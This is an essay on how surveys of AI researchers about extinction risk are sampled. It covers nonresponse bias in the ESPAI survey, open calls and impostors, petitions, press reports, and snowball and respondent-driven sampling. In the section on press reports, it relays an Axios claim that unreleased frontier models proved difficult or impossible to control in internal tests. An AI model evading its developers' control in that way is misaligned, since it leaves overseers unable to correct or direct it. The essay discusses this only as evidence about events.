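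Grace says that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. She adds that it would be odd to spend around $100,000 on payments that reduce bias while trying to introduce it. This is a reasonable defence of the team's motives, but it doesn't address how a sponsor's name affects respondents. In the gun control experiment, the name alone changed people's answers.

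The best-supported objection is that people who care about AI risk are more likely to take a survey about the future of AI. Grace agrees that this is probably true of AI safety researchers, and a handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. But she argues that there are too few safety researchers to matter. She treats the 10.3% of respondents who had thought extensively about AI's effects on society as a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety.

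The numbers support her. Even if all of those 10.3% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, removing them would leave a sample in which about 53% gave at least 5%, so the median would still be 5%.

Some researchers stay away for the opposite reason, to prevent the consequences they expect from such research. In 2024, the team added a link for people to explain why they were declining. Only 12 people used it, and two of them gave this as one of their reasons. The consequences they had in mind included support for slowing AI down and long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll that put such objectors at something like 10% of nonrespondents. She thinks that figure is too high, and says that even 10% would have a small effect.

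That can be checked against the 2023 figures. If 10% of nonrespondents were objectors who would all have answered below 5%, and the other nonrespondents would have answered as the respondents did, then 53% of everyone invited would have given at least 5%, so the median would still be at least 5%. It would fall below 5% if objectors made up 16% of nonrespondents. Two out of 12 is 17%, but a sample of 12 volunteers can't establish whether the true share is above or below 16%.

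### What the "thought little" check can exclude

Grace's main evidence against topic bias comes from the respondents who had thought least about the topic. These respondents said they had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning that the subject had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median probability for extinction or a similar loss of power was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so people with a long-standing interest in AI risk can't be responsible for the headline figure.

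The answers on extremely bad outcomes show a similar pattern once an apparent error in the paper is corrected. Grace and colleagues report that 34% of those who had thought little gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 71% of those who had thought a lot. The second figure can't be correct, because the same appendix gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. The table's figures for good and bad outcomes seem to be swapped in that column. If so, the true figure is 41%, which also fits the overall result of 38%. The gap between 34% and 41% is modest, so attracting too many people who think about the subject would not have changed the total by much.

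The check is less informative about everyone else. A sceptic who has thought hard about AI risk, rejected it and refused the survey belongs to the group that has thought a lot about the subject, and excluding that group doesn't make up for the sceptic's missing answers.

Selection could also occur among people who have hardly thought about the matter. Grace argues that if someone has barely considered a topic, it is unlikely to be a major factor in whether they spend a quarter of an hour on a survey. That seems right, but a minor factor may be enough to cause selection. Someone who expects great things from AI may find a survey on its future slightly more worthwhile than a colleague who thinks the field is overhyped. The first person is also likely to give higher probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, even if they have never worried about extinction.

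Academics, industry staff, Europeans and North Americans all gave a median answer of 5% on extinction. This shared median is also weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because answers cluster at 5%.

### How much bias would move the median

According to AI Impacts, either the results reflect the broad population of researchers or they are caused by "massive bias in who responds". We can use the arithmetic in the previous section to calculate how large that bias would have to be.

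In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%. The odds that a respondent held that view were therefore 57.8 to 42.2, or 1.37. These odds equal the odds among all the authors multiplied by the selection ratio, which is how many times as likely authors with that view were to respond as authors without it. If the ratio were just over 1.37, the odds among all the authors would be below 1, so fewer than half would hold that view and the true median would be below 5%.

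With an overall response rate of 15%, a ratio of 1.4 would mean that 17.3% of the more worried authors responded and 12.7% of the less worried, which is not a massive difference. The team's own comparison found larger gaps between people in industry and academia, and between men and women. Those gaps don't show that response rates differed by opinion, but they do show that differences of this size are ordinary, even in a survey with generous payment and four reminders.

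The true median could also be higher than the survey found. For it to be 10% or more, people who would answer less than 10% would have to be about 1.6 times as likely to respond as the others. That is only somewhat more bias than a lower true median would require.

Other ways of stating the result are much less sensitive to differences in response rates. The table applies the same formula to the share of researchers above each threshold, assuming that those above it are more likely to respond.

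| Chance given to an extremely bad outcome | Share of respondents | True share at a selection ratio of 1.5 | At 2 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 58% | 48% | 41% | 31% |
| At least 10% | 38% | 29% | 23% | 17% |
| At least 25% | 10% | 7% | 5% | 4% |

Even if the more worried authors were three times as likely to respond, nearly a third of all authors would still give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The worried authors would have to be 12 times as likely to respond for that share to fall to a tenth. Grace says that one purpose of the survey is to test the common claim that nobody working in AI worries about extinction. The sample is easily good enough for that purpose, but not for establishing that the typical author says 5% rather than 2% or 3%.

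Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers from the same two conferences as the early ESPAI rounds and had a slightly higher response rate than ESPAI in 2022, but their median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace notes that their question was similar to hers but not identical. The wording, the year, or a modest difference in who responded could each plausibly explain the difference in medians, which is a good reason to quote the ESPAI median as "a few per cent".

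Direct evidence on the people who didn't respond would be more informative than any of these calculations. Grace considers nonresponse bias one of the survey's main remaining limitations, and suggests paying some researchers much more than $50 to see whether the answers change.

### Whom a list of authors leaves out

The discussion so far covers only people who received an invitation. A sampling frame built from publications also has coverage error because it misses some researchers, and sending more reminders can't reduce that error.

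The 2023 list left out anyone who had no paper at the six venues in 2022. Some of these people had a paper rejected or were between projects, and others publish elsewhere. Language researchers, for instance, have their own conferences, and the NLP Community Metasurvey put its target population at 6,323 people. Some of them also publish at NeurIPS or ICML, but the rest could not have received the ESPAI invitation, even though language models are central to the debate about AI risk.

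The list also leans towards people early in their careers. Machine learning papers often have many authors, including students, and each author counts once, so a doctoral student with one co-authored paper has the same weight as the head of a laboratory. The student is also probably more likely to have time for the survey. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years.

People in industry are underrepresented for two reasons. Companies publish only part of their research, so many of their engineers are never on the list of authors to email, and those who are listed respond less often. These effects multiply. If half of a company's researchers were on the list, compared with all of a university's, and those listed were 61% as likely to respond as university researchers, a company researcher would be about 30% as likely as a university researcher to be in the sample.

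Industry and academic respondents have the same median, but that doesn't remove this problem, because "industry" in the ESPAI data includes everyone who publishes, from bank analysts to chip designers. Frontier lab staff are a small part of that group. The list also misses people like the engineer and the analyst in the earlier example, who know a lot about AI or its risks but don't write conference papers.

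The title of the 2023 paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describes the sample accurately. In the appendix, however, Grace and colleagues conclude that most AI researchers saw human extinction, or something comparably bad, as a real possibility. Generalizing from authors to researchers assumes that people who publish at these six venues think like those who don't, and the survey has no data on whether they do.

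## Recruiting through public channels: open calls, social media and the press

In **public-channel recruitment**, survey teams issue open calls through social media, newsletters, podcasts, the press or mailing lists. This can reach people who appear on no list of authors, such as an engineer at an AI company who publishes no papers and so will never receive an ESPAI invitation. However, the team does not know who had the chance to answer.

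### From a post to a dataset

When a survey team recruits AI researchers by posting a link to a survey on AI risk on a social network, each step between the post and a completed response can favour some opinions over others. Respondents have to follow the account, see the post, click on the link, qualify as AI researchers and finish the questionnaire.

People choose what to follow, so a newsletter about AI safety has many worried readers, and one for technology investors probably has many enthusiasts. Posting a survey invitation in both doesn't guarantee a balanced sample, because nobody knows the right proportions of the two groups.

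When researchers post a call for participants on a social network, the network's algorithm determines which followers see it and whether anyone else does. Such algorithms tend to promote posts that get reactions, so a call that mentions extinction may reach more people than a neutral one. People also share posts with followers who largely agree with them. *Key open questions about the transition to AGI* (Wood) describes a planned open survey whose participants post some of their answers on their own blogs and link back to the questionnaire, so readers who follow those links have just seen someone else's answers.

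People are more likely to click if the topic interests them, as in the birdwatching experiment, so this step favours those with strong views in either direction.

The team also has to decide who qualifies to take the survey. A strict rule, such as having a paper at a major conference, would exclude engineers without such papers whom an open call could have reached. A loose rule, such as "works on AI", lets in campaigners and hobbyists, who probably have stronger opinions about AI than most researchers do. People who dislike the questions are also more likely to quit partway through.

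Even if each of these effects is small, together they can bias the sample substantially. If worried researchers were 1.3 times as likely as others to pass each of the five steps, they would be 3.7 times as likely to end up in the dataset. If 40% of researchers in the field were worried, 71% of those in the dataset would be.

A survey team that recruits through public channels can't calculate a response rate, because it doesn't know how many eligible people saw the call. A social network can report how many times it displayed a post, but not how many of the viewers were AI researchers. A newsletter's subscriber count includes people who never opened that issue and leaves out anyone who got it from a colleague. OPRE (2024), a research office of the US government, notes that samples of this kind have no sampling frame, and calls each person's probability of taking part "unknown (and unknowable)".

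### A 2025 survey of scientists who program

*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) describes an open recruitment in detail. The survey covered the use of AI coding tools, not AI risk, but it had the same problem that no list of the population existed.

The survey team posted in the online chat groups of two scientific programming communities and a programming group at the University of Michigan. They also advertised in two monthly newsletters and an online discussion group, and emailed 18,851 university employees with "research" in their job title. Respondents could enter a draw for one of five $100 prizes.

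Between 10 July and 25 August 2025, the team collected 1,272 responses and then removed those from:

- 283 people who did not finish
- 8 who did not agree to all the consent questions
- 102 who never program for their research
- 1 who described a use that had nothing to do with science
- 9 whose research group does not publish peer-reviewed work

That leaves 869, one more than the 868 responses the team analysed.

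O'Brien and colleagues say they can't calculate a response rate because recipients could pass the link on. The rate for the Michigan mailing was at most 6.7%, which assumes every response came from people on that list. A separate link for each channel would have shown how many responses each one produced.

The sample was much narrower than the range of channels suggests. About 97% of respondents worked in the United States, and 38% were graduate student research assistants. Only 21 people called themselves research software engineers, although the team had advertised in that profession's newsletter and chat group. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that members of the profession may have given other job titles. Alternatively, most of the responses may have come from the Michigan mailing, since the job title "graduate student research assistant" contains the word "research".

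The students used AI tools more than any other group, so a sample with more professors would probably have shown lower use overall. The team describe their respondents as a convenience sample and mostly compare groups within it. The mix of job titles affects those comparisons less than it affects the overall figure, although selection within each group can still distort them.

### Impostors, bots and eligibility checks

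Anyone can answer a survey through an open link, including people who lie about their job to collect a payment. Some people answer several times, and some write bots that fill in the form hundreds of times. The ESPAI team largely avoided this by sending each invited author a private link.

Paying respondents on an open link also gives non-researchers a reason to pose as researchers. The draw in the programming survey was worth about 40 cents per response, which is little incentive to lie. If a team offered ESPAI's $50 on an open link, it would pay $10,000 for 200 false entries.

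How much impostors distort a survey's results depends on the question. If 950 researchers respond, 40% of them worried, and 50 impostors tick boxes at random, the share of worried respondents rises only to 40.5%. If the impostors are campaigners who all claim to be worried, it rises to 43%. But if 20 of the real researchers work at frontier labs and 30 of the impostors say they do, most of the "lab staff" in the results are fake. Results for small groups are the most vulnerable, including those for frontier-lab staff, whose views readers most want to know.

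Impostors can also distort estimates of extinction risk. If real researchers give an average probability of 10%, and 5% of respondents are impostors who enter random numbers between 0 and 100, the overall average rises to about 12%. The median would move much less.

Eligibility questions mainly catch honest people who misunderstood the call. Within the first 40 responses to the programming survey, a team member noticed that someone from the private sector had described an unscientific use of AI. The team then added the question about peer-reviewed work, and nine people answered no. An ineligible person who wanted the prize could have answered yes. Reading the written answers, as the team did, is a better check, but a language model can now produce a convincing description of someone's research in seconds.

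Technical checks can prevent some repeat responses. The platform for the survey in *Medical Students' Acceptance of Digital Entrustable Professional Activities* used cookies and IP addresses to block them. This stops casual repeaters but not someone with several devices and connections, and it may block colleagues who share a university network. O'Brien and colleagues did not record IP addresses, to protect respondents' anonymity, so they could not use them to look for duplicates.

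A survey team can get stronger proof of who respondents are by asking for a work email address or a publication, but engineers who fear their employers are among the least likely to provide a work address. To avoid this problem, an outside organisation can check people's identities and give them single-use codes, so that the survey team sees only the codes and the answers. Respondents still have to trust that the organisation and the survey team won't compare records.

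### What reporting standards require

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) classes people recruited through social media or personal networks as a nonprobability sample. Its disclosure rules for members also cover such samples. Under *AAPOR Required Disclosure Elements*, researchers should report the dates of data collection and the sample size for each frame, list or panel. For an open call, the natural equivalent of these sample sizes is the number of responses from each channel.

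AAPOR has been less consistent about margins of error. In a talk criticising opt-in samples at AAPOR's 2026 conference, the pollster Gary Langer quoted its earlier advice that a margin of sampling error for such a sample is "misleading" and that researchers should avoid calling these samples representative (Langer, 2026). Yet AAPOR's non-binding guidance (AAPOR, 2016) includes the ordinary margin-of-error formula for a simple random sample among four common ways of expressing the precision of a nonprobability sample. That formula doesn't account for bias that arises between posting a call for participants and compiling the dataset. According to the *AAPOR Report on Online Panels*, even researchers who work with nonprobability panels generally agree that the biases are significant.

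Medical researchers have a more specific checklist for web surveys, called CHERRIES, which Gunther Eysenbach published in 2004. Under *Improving the Quality of Web Surveys*, the article that introduced it, authors should state whether a survey was open to every visitor or only to a known sample, whether the sample was one of convenience, and how they first contacted people. They should also report three rates:

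- **View rate:** visitors to the survey divided by visitors to the site
- **Participation rate:** people who agreed to take part divided by visitors to the survey's first page
- **Completion rate:** people who finished divided by people who agreed to take part

The original checklist had these fractions upside down. Eysenbach (2012), in *Correction*, fixed them and warned that incorrect copies might still be in circulation.

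The programming survey had a completion rate of roughly 78%. This is much higher than any response rate in this field, but it covers only people who had already started the survey. The team couldn't calculate the other two rates because it had no count of visitors. The medical student survey also lacked this count, because it had no access logs.

Many teams don't follow the checklist closely. *Quality of reporting web-based and non-web-based survey studies* reviewed 100 published web surveys and found that 74 reported the target population, the sampling frame and whether the sample was a convenience sample. Only four fully described how they obtained consent. A sample can be badly biased even if the team reports every item, but readers will know where to look for the bias.

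### The AAAI panel survey

The public account of one widely quoted survey of AI researchers gives little detail by those standards. AAAI (2025) sought the opinion of its whole community for its report on the future of AI research and received 475 responses. Of the respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

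AAAI's office staff prepared and delivered the questionnaire, and *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as coming from AAAI members. These details suggest that AAAI sent the survey to its members and did not post an open call. The introduction to AAAI's report describes the survey but gives neither the number of invitations nor a response rate, so readers can't calculate how many members didn't respond. AAAI's executive director, Meredith Ellison, said in an interview with Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026) that the aim was to include as much of the community as possible. The survey received 475 responses, which is not very many given that AAAI's 2026 conference had about 10,000 attendees.

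Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on, adding another round of self-selection. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot). The chapter on embodied AI includes a warning about this.

Many respondents also seem to have skipped the questions on ethics and safety. Most of the percentages in that chapter, such as 58.75% and 49.38%, fit a group of 160 people, about a third of the 475 respondents. AAAI reports that 67.5% found the topic relevant or very relevant to their own research, which would be 108 people. If none of those who skipped the questions felt the same way, the share among all respondents would be 23%.

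The survey's most quoted result is that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) took this to mean that a majority of academics in the field shared the scepticism of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The Decoder's headline referred to "most AI researchers". The 475 respondents were self-selected and a third of them were not mainly academics, so neither description follows directly from the result.

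They may still have been right at the time. Sceptics could have been a minority of AAAI's members only if they were more than three times as likely to answer as everyone else. That is possible, but it would take far less bias to move ESPAI's 5% median. However, the survey ended by early 2025, so it is weak evidence of what the same people think after the progress since then.

### A poll of an audience at Harvard

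In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about the danger of superhuman AI. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised counterarguments in a discussion with him. The organisers had advertised the event mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and a bookshop's mailing list. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered an anonymous poll before and after the event. Kestin and Soares published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

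Before the talk, the audience's median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was between 40% and 60%. In 2023, ESPAI respondents gave a median of 5% to a similar question. Some of the gap may be because the audience answered later and, unlike the ESPAI respondents, was told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

Another question had exactly the same wording as in earlier polls. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The populations and dates differ, so self-selection may not explain the whole difference. But an estimate of opinion at Harvard based on this audience would have been far above the undergraduate figure.

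After the event, the median rose to the 60% to 80% range, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Those who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt social pressure to give a higher number, although the poll was anonymous.

Survey teams should expect similar problems if they recruit at the end of a podcast or an essay about AI risk. The audience chose to listen or read, and has just taken in one side of the argument at length. Putting the survey link before the discussion would keep the argument from influencing people's answers, but the respondents would still be self-selected.

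The poll is not evidence of what AI researchers think, because only eight of the 89 people were faculty members or academic researchers, in any subject. Ten described their knowledge as "expert level", but the question was how much they had heard about the arguments, not whether they worked on AI. Two of those ten lowered their estimate after the event, and none raised it.

### Open letters

People also cite public statements as if they were surveys. One example is the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,134 signatures on 28 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The count soon reached 1,171, and by September the petition listed 1,386 employees.

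If the names are genuine, at least 1,386 people at these companies agreed with the statement enough to sign it. This refutes the claim that only outsiders want a way to slow AI development, especially since the signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The minimum applies only to the wording they signed, and nobody could work out an average probability of extinction from their names. They requested tools for pacing AI development and, as Stan points out, did not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. Comments that some signers added show that their views varied. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and that going slower would buy time. Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, wrote about enormous benefits as well as risks. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, supported the idea but warned that a bad implementation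 could make things worse.

The count also can't be converted into a share of staff, because there is no agreed total of eligible people. The 1,386 signers would be 14% of 10,000 eligible people, but less than 3% of 50,000. People could also disagree about which companies to include, since the signers come from small firms such as Thinking Machines as well as from Google and Meta.

Some people who did not sign may disagree with the letter, while others may not have seen it, may dislike petitions or may want something stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, so signing it carried less risk there than criticising the company would have, and some staff may have felt that their managers expected them to sign. The 215 people who signed after July had not necessarily changed their minds.

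### Resignations and press reports

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and warned that the rush towards self-improving superintelligence was "gambling with our lives". *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) opened with only this resignation, although its headline referred to "researchers". A day later, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that others had backed Coxon, including Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

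These warnings are good evidence of what Coxon and Christiano believe, and their reasons deserve attention whatever their colleagues think. But the warnings don't show how common that belief is. The press is more likely to cover a researcher who resigns in alarm than one who stays because she thinks the risks are manageable. The two statements also aren't independent, because Christiano was supporting a warning that Coxon had already made public.

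Mills (2026) reported in the November Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release. She based this claim about prevalence on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, some of them outside the companies.

The word "many" could mean 50 people or 2,000. Two dozen well-connected sources might describe the mood of a company accurately, but they might also mostly know people who share their concerns. Worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Some sources expected a technical solution, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. This disagreement makes it less likely that Mills heard from a single faction, but the share of employees who are worried is still unknown.

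Her report is stronger evidence about events than about opinion. The sources told her that the unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. A few witnesses can establish that such a test happened, but even a few dozen people are too few to show what thousands of their colleagues think of it. A survey of published authors probably wouldn't have uncovered the tests.

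### The case for public channels

Public channels are sometimes the only practical way to reach people such as lab engineers who don't publish, analysts at non-profits and researchers who recently left a company. Open calls are also fast. O'Brien and colleagues received more than a thousand responses in under seven weeks, while the ESPAI team first had to find more than 20,000 addresses. Teams that use open calls also don't have to harvest email addresses or write to strangers.

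These advantages matter most when the aim is to find out which opinions and arguments exist. If an open survey finds 40 verified lab employees who would refuse to work on a certain kind of model, at least 40 such people exist, and their explanations may help anyone designing a larger survey. But an open call is a poor way to find out whether they make up 2% or 50% of the staff.

A team that wants percentages could run an open call alongside an emailed survey, with the same questions and a different link for each. It could then compare the answers of the authors it emailed with those of open-call respondents who had published at the conferences used to build the email list. Both groups would come from the same list of authors, so a large difference would suggest that the open call attracts people with particular views. The team would then have good reason not to take percentages from its unpublished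 respondents, for whom it cannot make this comparison.

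## Recruiting by referral: snowball and respondent-driven sampling

An engineer at an AI company may ignore an email from a stranger and never see an open call, yet agree to take a survey when a colleague recommends it. Survey teams that recruit by referral therefore ask participants to name or invite people they know. But people tend to know others like themselves, a pattern that sociologists call **homophily**, so a team that starts with researchers worried about AI risk will probably recruit more worried researchers through them.

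### How a referral chain works

In **snowball sampling**, the team starts with a few participants, called seeds. Each seed refers other members of the target population, who form the first wave. They refer the second wave, and so on. The team stops when it has enough people or waves or, in many interview studies, when new participants raise no new points.

Goodman's *Snowball Sampling* (1961) defined a strict version that starts with a random sample from a known population. Each person in the sample names a fixed number of people, such as their three best friends. The team then asks anyone new the same question, and repeats this for a fixed number of stages. Goodman wanted to measure relationships, such as how many pairs of people would name each other, and his design does this efficiently. If each person names one other, asking 100 random people and then everyone they name estimates the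 number of such pairs with at most half the variance of asking 200 random people.

Later researchers kept the referrals but usually gave up the random start, because they were studying people whom no list covered. Biernacki and Waldorf (1981), in an article also called *Snowball Sampling*, describe a study of 100 people who had stopped using heroin on their own and 100 who had stopped after treatment. The researchers had to manage the referral chains constantly by finding people to start them, checking that each new person was eligible and controlling how many participants came from any one chain. A team studying AI companies would have to do the same, since someone referred as a "lab researcher" might work in marketing, and a single safety team could supply half the sample.

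A snowball sample without a random start isn't a probability sample, because nobody can calculate each person's chance of being included. Gile and Handcock (2009), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, conclude that most snowball samples of hard-to-reach groups therefore don't allow valid statistical inference.

### How the seeds affect the result

Suppose a third of a lab's staff are worried about AI risk. Worried staff refer a worried colleague 80% of the time, and other staff do so 10% of the time. If all the seeds are worried, 80% of the first wave will be too. In the second wave, the worried share will be (0.80 × 0.80) + (0.20 × 0.10) = 66%.

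| Seeds | Worried among seeds | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | All four groups, if equal in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All worried | 100% | 80% | 66% | 56% | 76% |
| None worried | 0% | 10% | 17% | 22% | 12% |

The true share of worried staff is 33% in both rows. Two teams using the same method at the same lab could report 76% and 12% only because they started with different people.

Each wave closes 30% of the remaining gap between the sample and the lab, so the influence of the seeds fades. But if all the seeds are worried, it takes eight waves of referrals to get within five points of the true share, and few snowball studies of busy professionals are likely to run that long. Later waves tend to be larger than earlier ones, which reduces the bias a little. If everyone refers two people who take part, the pooled figure after three waves is 65%, compared with 76% if the waves are equal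 in size.

### Respondent-driven sampling

**Respondent-driven sampling** is meant to produce usable percentages from referrals. Heckathorn (1997), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, introduced it for "hidden" populations, which have no sampling frame and whose members may be at risk if they acknowledge belonging. Lab staff also have no sampling frame. They can usually say where they work, but some may not want others to know that they worry about their employer's products.

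Each participant receives a small, fixed number of coupons, often three, to pass on to people they know in the target population. The coupons have serial numbers, so the team can record who recruited whom. Participants typically earn one reward for taking part and another for each person they recruit. They also report how many members of the target population they know.

Limiting the coupons stops one sociable seed from filling the sample with friends, and lengthens the chains for a given sample size. According to *Measuring transnational social fields through binational link-tracing sampling*, Heckathorn held that the bias from the seeds disappears after about four waves. The number of waves needed depends on how strong the homophily is, and in the lab example, 49% of the fourth wave would still be worried. Gile and Handcock also found in simulations that the usual number of waves is probably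 too small.

The other correction is for popularity. Someone with 30 contacts can receive a coupon from three times as many people as someone with 10. Volz and Heckathorn (2008), in *Probability Based Estimation Theory for Respondent Driven Sampling*, show that, once a chain has run long enough, a person's chance of selection is proportional to their number of contacts. Their estimator therefore weights each respondent by one divided by that number:

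estimated share = sum of (1 ÷ contacts) for worried respondents ÷ sum of (1 ÷ contacts) for all respondents

Suppose 60 of 100 respondents are worried and have 30 contacts each, while the other 40 have 10 contacts each. The worried respondents contribute 60 ÷ 30 = 2 and the others 40 ÷ 10 = 4. The estimated share of worried researchers is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%, although 60% of respondents are worried.

These weights can't correct for a bad choice of seeds. If everyone in the lab example had the same number of contacts, everyone would have the same weight, and the pooled figure would stay at 76%. Volz and Heckathorn recommend leaving the seeds out of the calculation, which would lower it to 67%. A team could also discard some of the early waves, but Volz and Heckathorn knew of no experimental evidence on how many to drop.

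### How precise the estimates are

Even when respondent-driven sampling is unbiased on average, a single survey can be far off. Goel and Salganik (2010) tested this in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling* by simulating surveys in 85 real networks whose members' characteristics were already known. One was a network of 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, from a study that focused on sex workers and drug injectors and their partners. The other 84 were friendship networks in American schools. Each simulated survey began with ten seeds, allowed up to three recruits per person and stopped at 500 people. They ran 10,000 surveys in each network, all of which met every assumption of the theory.

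The estimates were almost exactly right on average, but they varied widely from one survey to the next. The usual measure of this variation is the design effect, the variance of an estimate divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. The median design effect was 5.9 in the schools and 11 in Colorado Springs, so a referral sample of 500 was typically about as informative as a simple random sample of 85 people in the schools or 45 in Colorado Springs. For an opinion that 40% of people hold, the margin of error would be about 10 or 14 points respectively, compared with 4 for a simple random sample of 500.

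The standard formulas greatly underestimated this error. Intervals that should have included the true figure 95% of the time typically did so 62% of the time in the schools and 52% in Colorado Springs. *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling* (2013) also concludes that the usual variance estimates are too low, "massively so".

For most of the characteristics that Goel and Salganik examined, weighting by contacts was about as accurate as taking the plain average of the sample, because popular people differed little from others. Weighting did much better for a few characteristics related to popularity, such as being a sex worker. In other simulations, *Bias-Variance and Breadth-Depth Tradeoffs in Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2012) found that the weights often reduced bias but greatly increased variance.

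Allowing more referrals per person fills a sample faster, but the extra respondents may add little information because so many come from the same part of the network. Rohe (2015), in *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects*, derived the referral rate above which precision improves more slowly than usual as the sample grows. This threshold is 1 ÷ λ², where λ measures how clustered the network is. In the lab example, λ is the difference between the two referral rates, 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, so the threshold is about two recruits per person. With three recruits each, halving the standard error would take about 8.5 times as many respondents, compared with four times as many for a random sample.

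To detect reliably that the share of people holding an opinion had fallen from 40% to 30%, a team would need about 350 people in each of two random samples. Goel and Salganik calculate that with a design effect of 5, it would need 1,750 each time, which could exceed the entire research staff of some AI companies.

### Would the assumptions hold inside an AI company?

The theory requires a connected network, so that a chain of referrals can eventually reach anyone. This seems a fairly safe assumption within a single company, and people who move between labs connect the companies. Professional networks can also be dense. Volz and Heckathorn report that jazz musicians in New York, who were studied earlier with this method, had an average of 109 contacts in their profession. A team working on a secret project might still be hard to reach.

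Respondents must also report accurately how many contacts they have, and few people could say how many AI researchers they know. In the example with 100 respondents, if the 60 worried ones each reported 20 contacts when they had 30, the estimate would rise from 33% to 43%. The method also assumes that if one person could invite another, the reverse is true. A junior engineer may feel able to invite a close teammate but not the chief scientist, who could easily invite the engineer.

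The standard estimator also assumes that the sample is a small part of the population, because it treats people as if they could enter the sample more than once. A team that recruited 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers would violate this assumption. Gile and Handcock found that the estimator can be substantially biased when a survey covers a large share of the population.

The least plausible assumption is that participants recruit at random from the people they know. The theory allows for worried staff who mostly know other worried staff, as long as they don't also favour worried contacts when handing out coupons. Suppose a third of the lab is worried, and so are a third of each person's contacts, but all participants pick a worried colleague 60% of the time because they expect that person to have more to say. Every wave after the seeds will then be 60% worried, however long the chain.

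Volz and Heckathorn reply that non-random choices of whom to invite do not bias the results if they are unrelated to what the survey measures, and that recruitment has looked random in most studies. In a survey on AI risk, those choices are probably related to the views being measured. An employee who worries about being reported will invite someone they trust, who may well have already voiced the same doubts to them.

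Participants can pass on the coupons without giving the survey team any names, which protects people who decline. But the serial numbers record who invited whom, which could help an employer trace a leak. Staff who know this may refuse to recruit anyone.

The closest precedent is probably Wejnert and Heckathorn's test on students at an American university, as described by Gile and Handcock. The students referred one another by email and filled in web questionnaires, and 159 out of about 13,000 took part. Most of the confidence intervals included the true figures, though there was evidence of biased referral. Goel and Salganik add that the estimates were generally within five percentage points of the truth, but most of the characteristics applied to less than 10% of students, so an error of five points was large. Students also risk very little by forwarding a questionnaire about campus life,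 so the test only weakly supports using the method in a lab.

### Interviews about automated AI research

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) used referrals in an interview study of 25 researchers, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked whether AI systems would take over AI research and what might follow, including an "intelligence explosion" in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

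The team invited 182 people, of whom 14% agreed. Participants came through three channels:

- **Literature (7 people):** authors whom the team found by searching for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion"
- **Conference workshops (8):** participants in relevant NeurIPS and ICLR workshops, including one on models that improve themselves without human supervision
- **Networks and referral (10):** people whom earlier participants recommended, and professional contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study

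The third channel combines people recommended by participants with people the team already knew through MATS, so readers can't tell how many of the ten were recommended. The final group included seven current and four former employees of frontier AI companies, nine academics, three people from elsewhere in industry and two from non-profits.

Field and colleagues tried to counter homophily by changing the referral question to ask for people who "might have thought deeply about this, might have a different angle, or disagree". According to *Novel Sampling Design for Respondent-driven Sampling* (2016), some respondent-driven studies similarly instruct participants to approach different types of people.

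This is a sensible way to find critics, though a participant could follow the instruction by naming a like-minded friend who had thought deeply. It also makes the sample less useful for estimating percentages. If participants on both sides named someone from the other side four times out of five, the sample would settle at half worried and half unworried, whether 5% or 50% of the field was worried.

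The most quoted result is that 20 of the 25 interviewees identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Even if the 25 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 61% to 91%. The sample was far from random, because the team looked for people who had worked on the subject. If researchers who saw a severe risk were four times as likely to be in the study, the true share who held this view would be 50%. Among the 182 people invited, the share could be anywhere from 11% to 97%, depending on what the 157 who weren't interviewed think.

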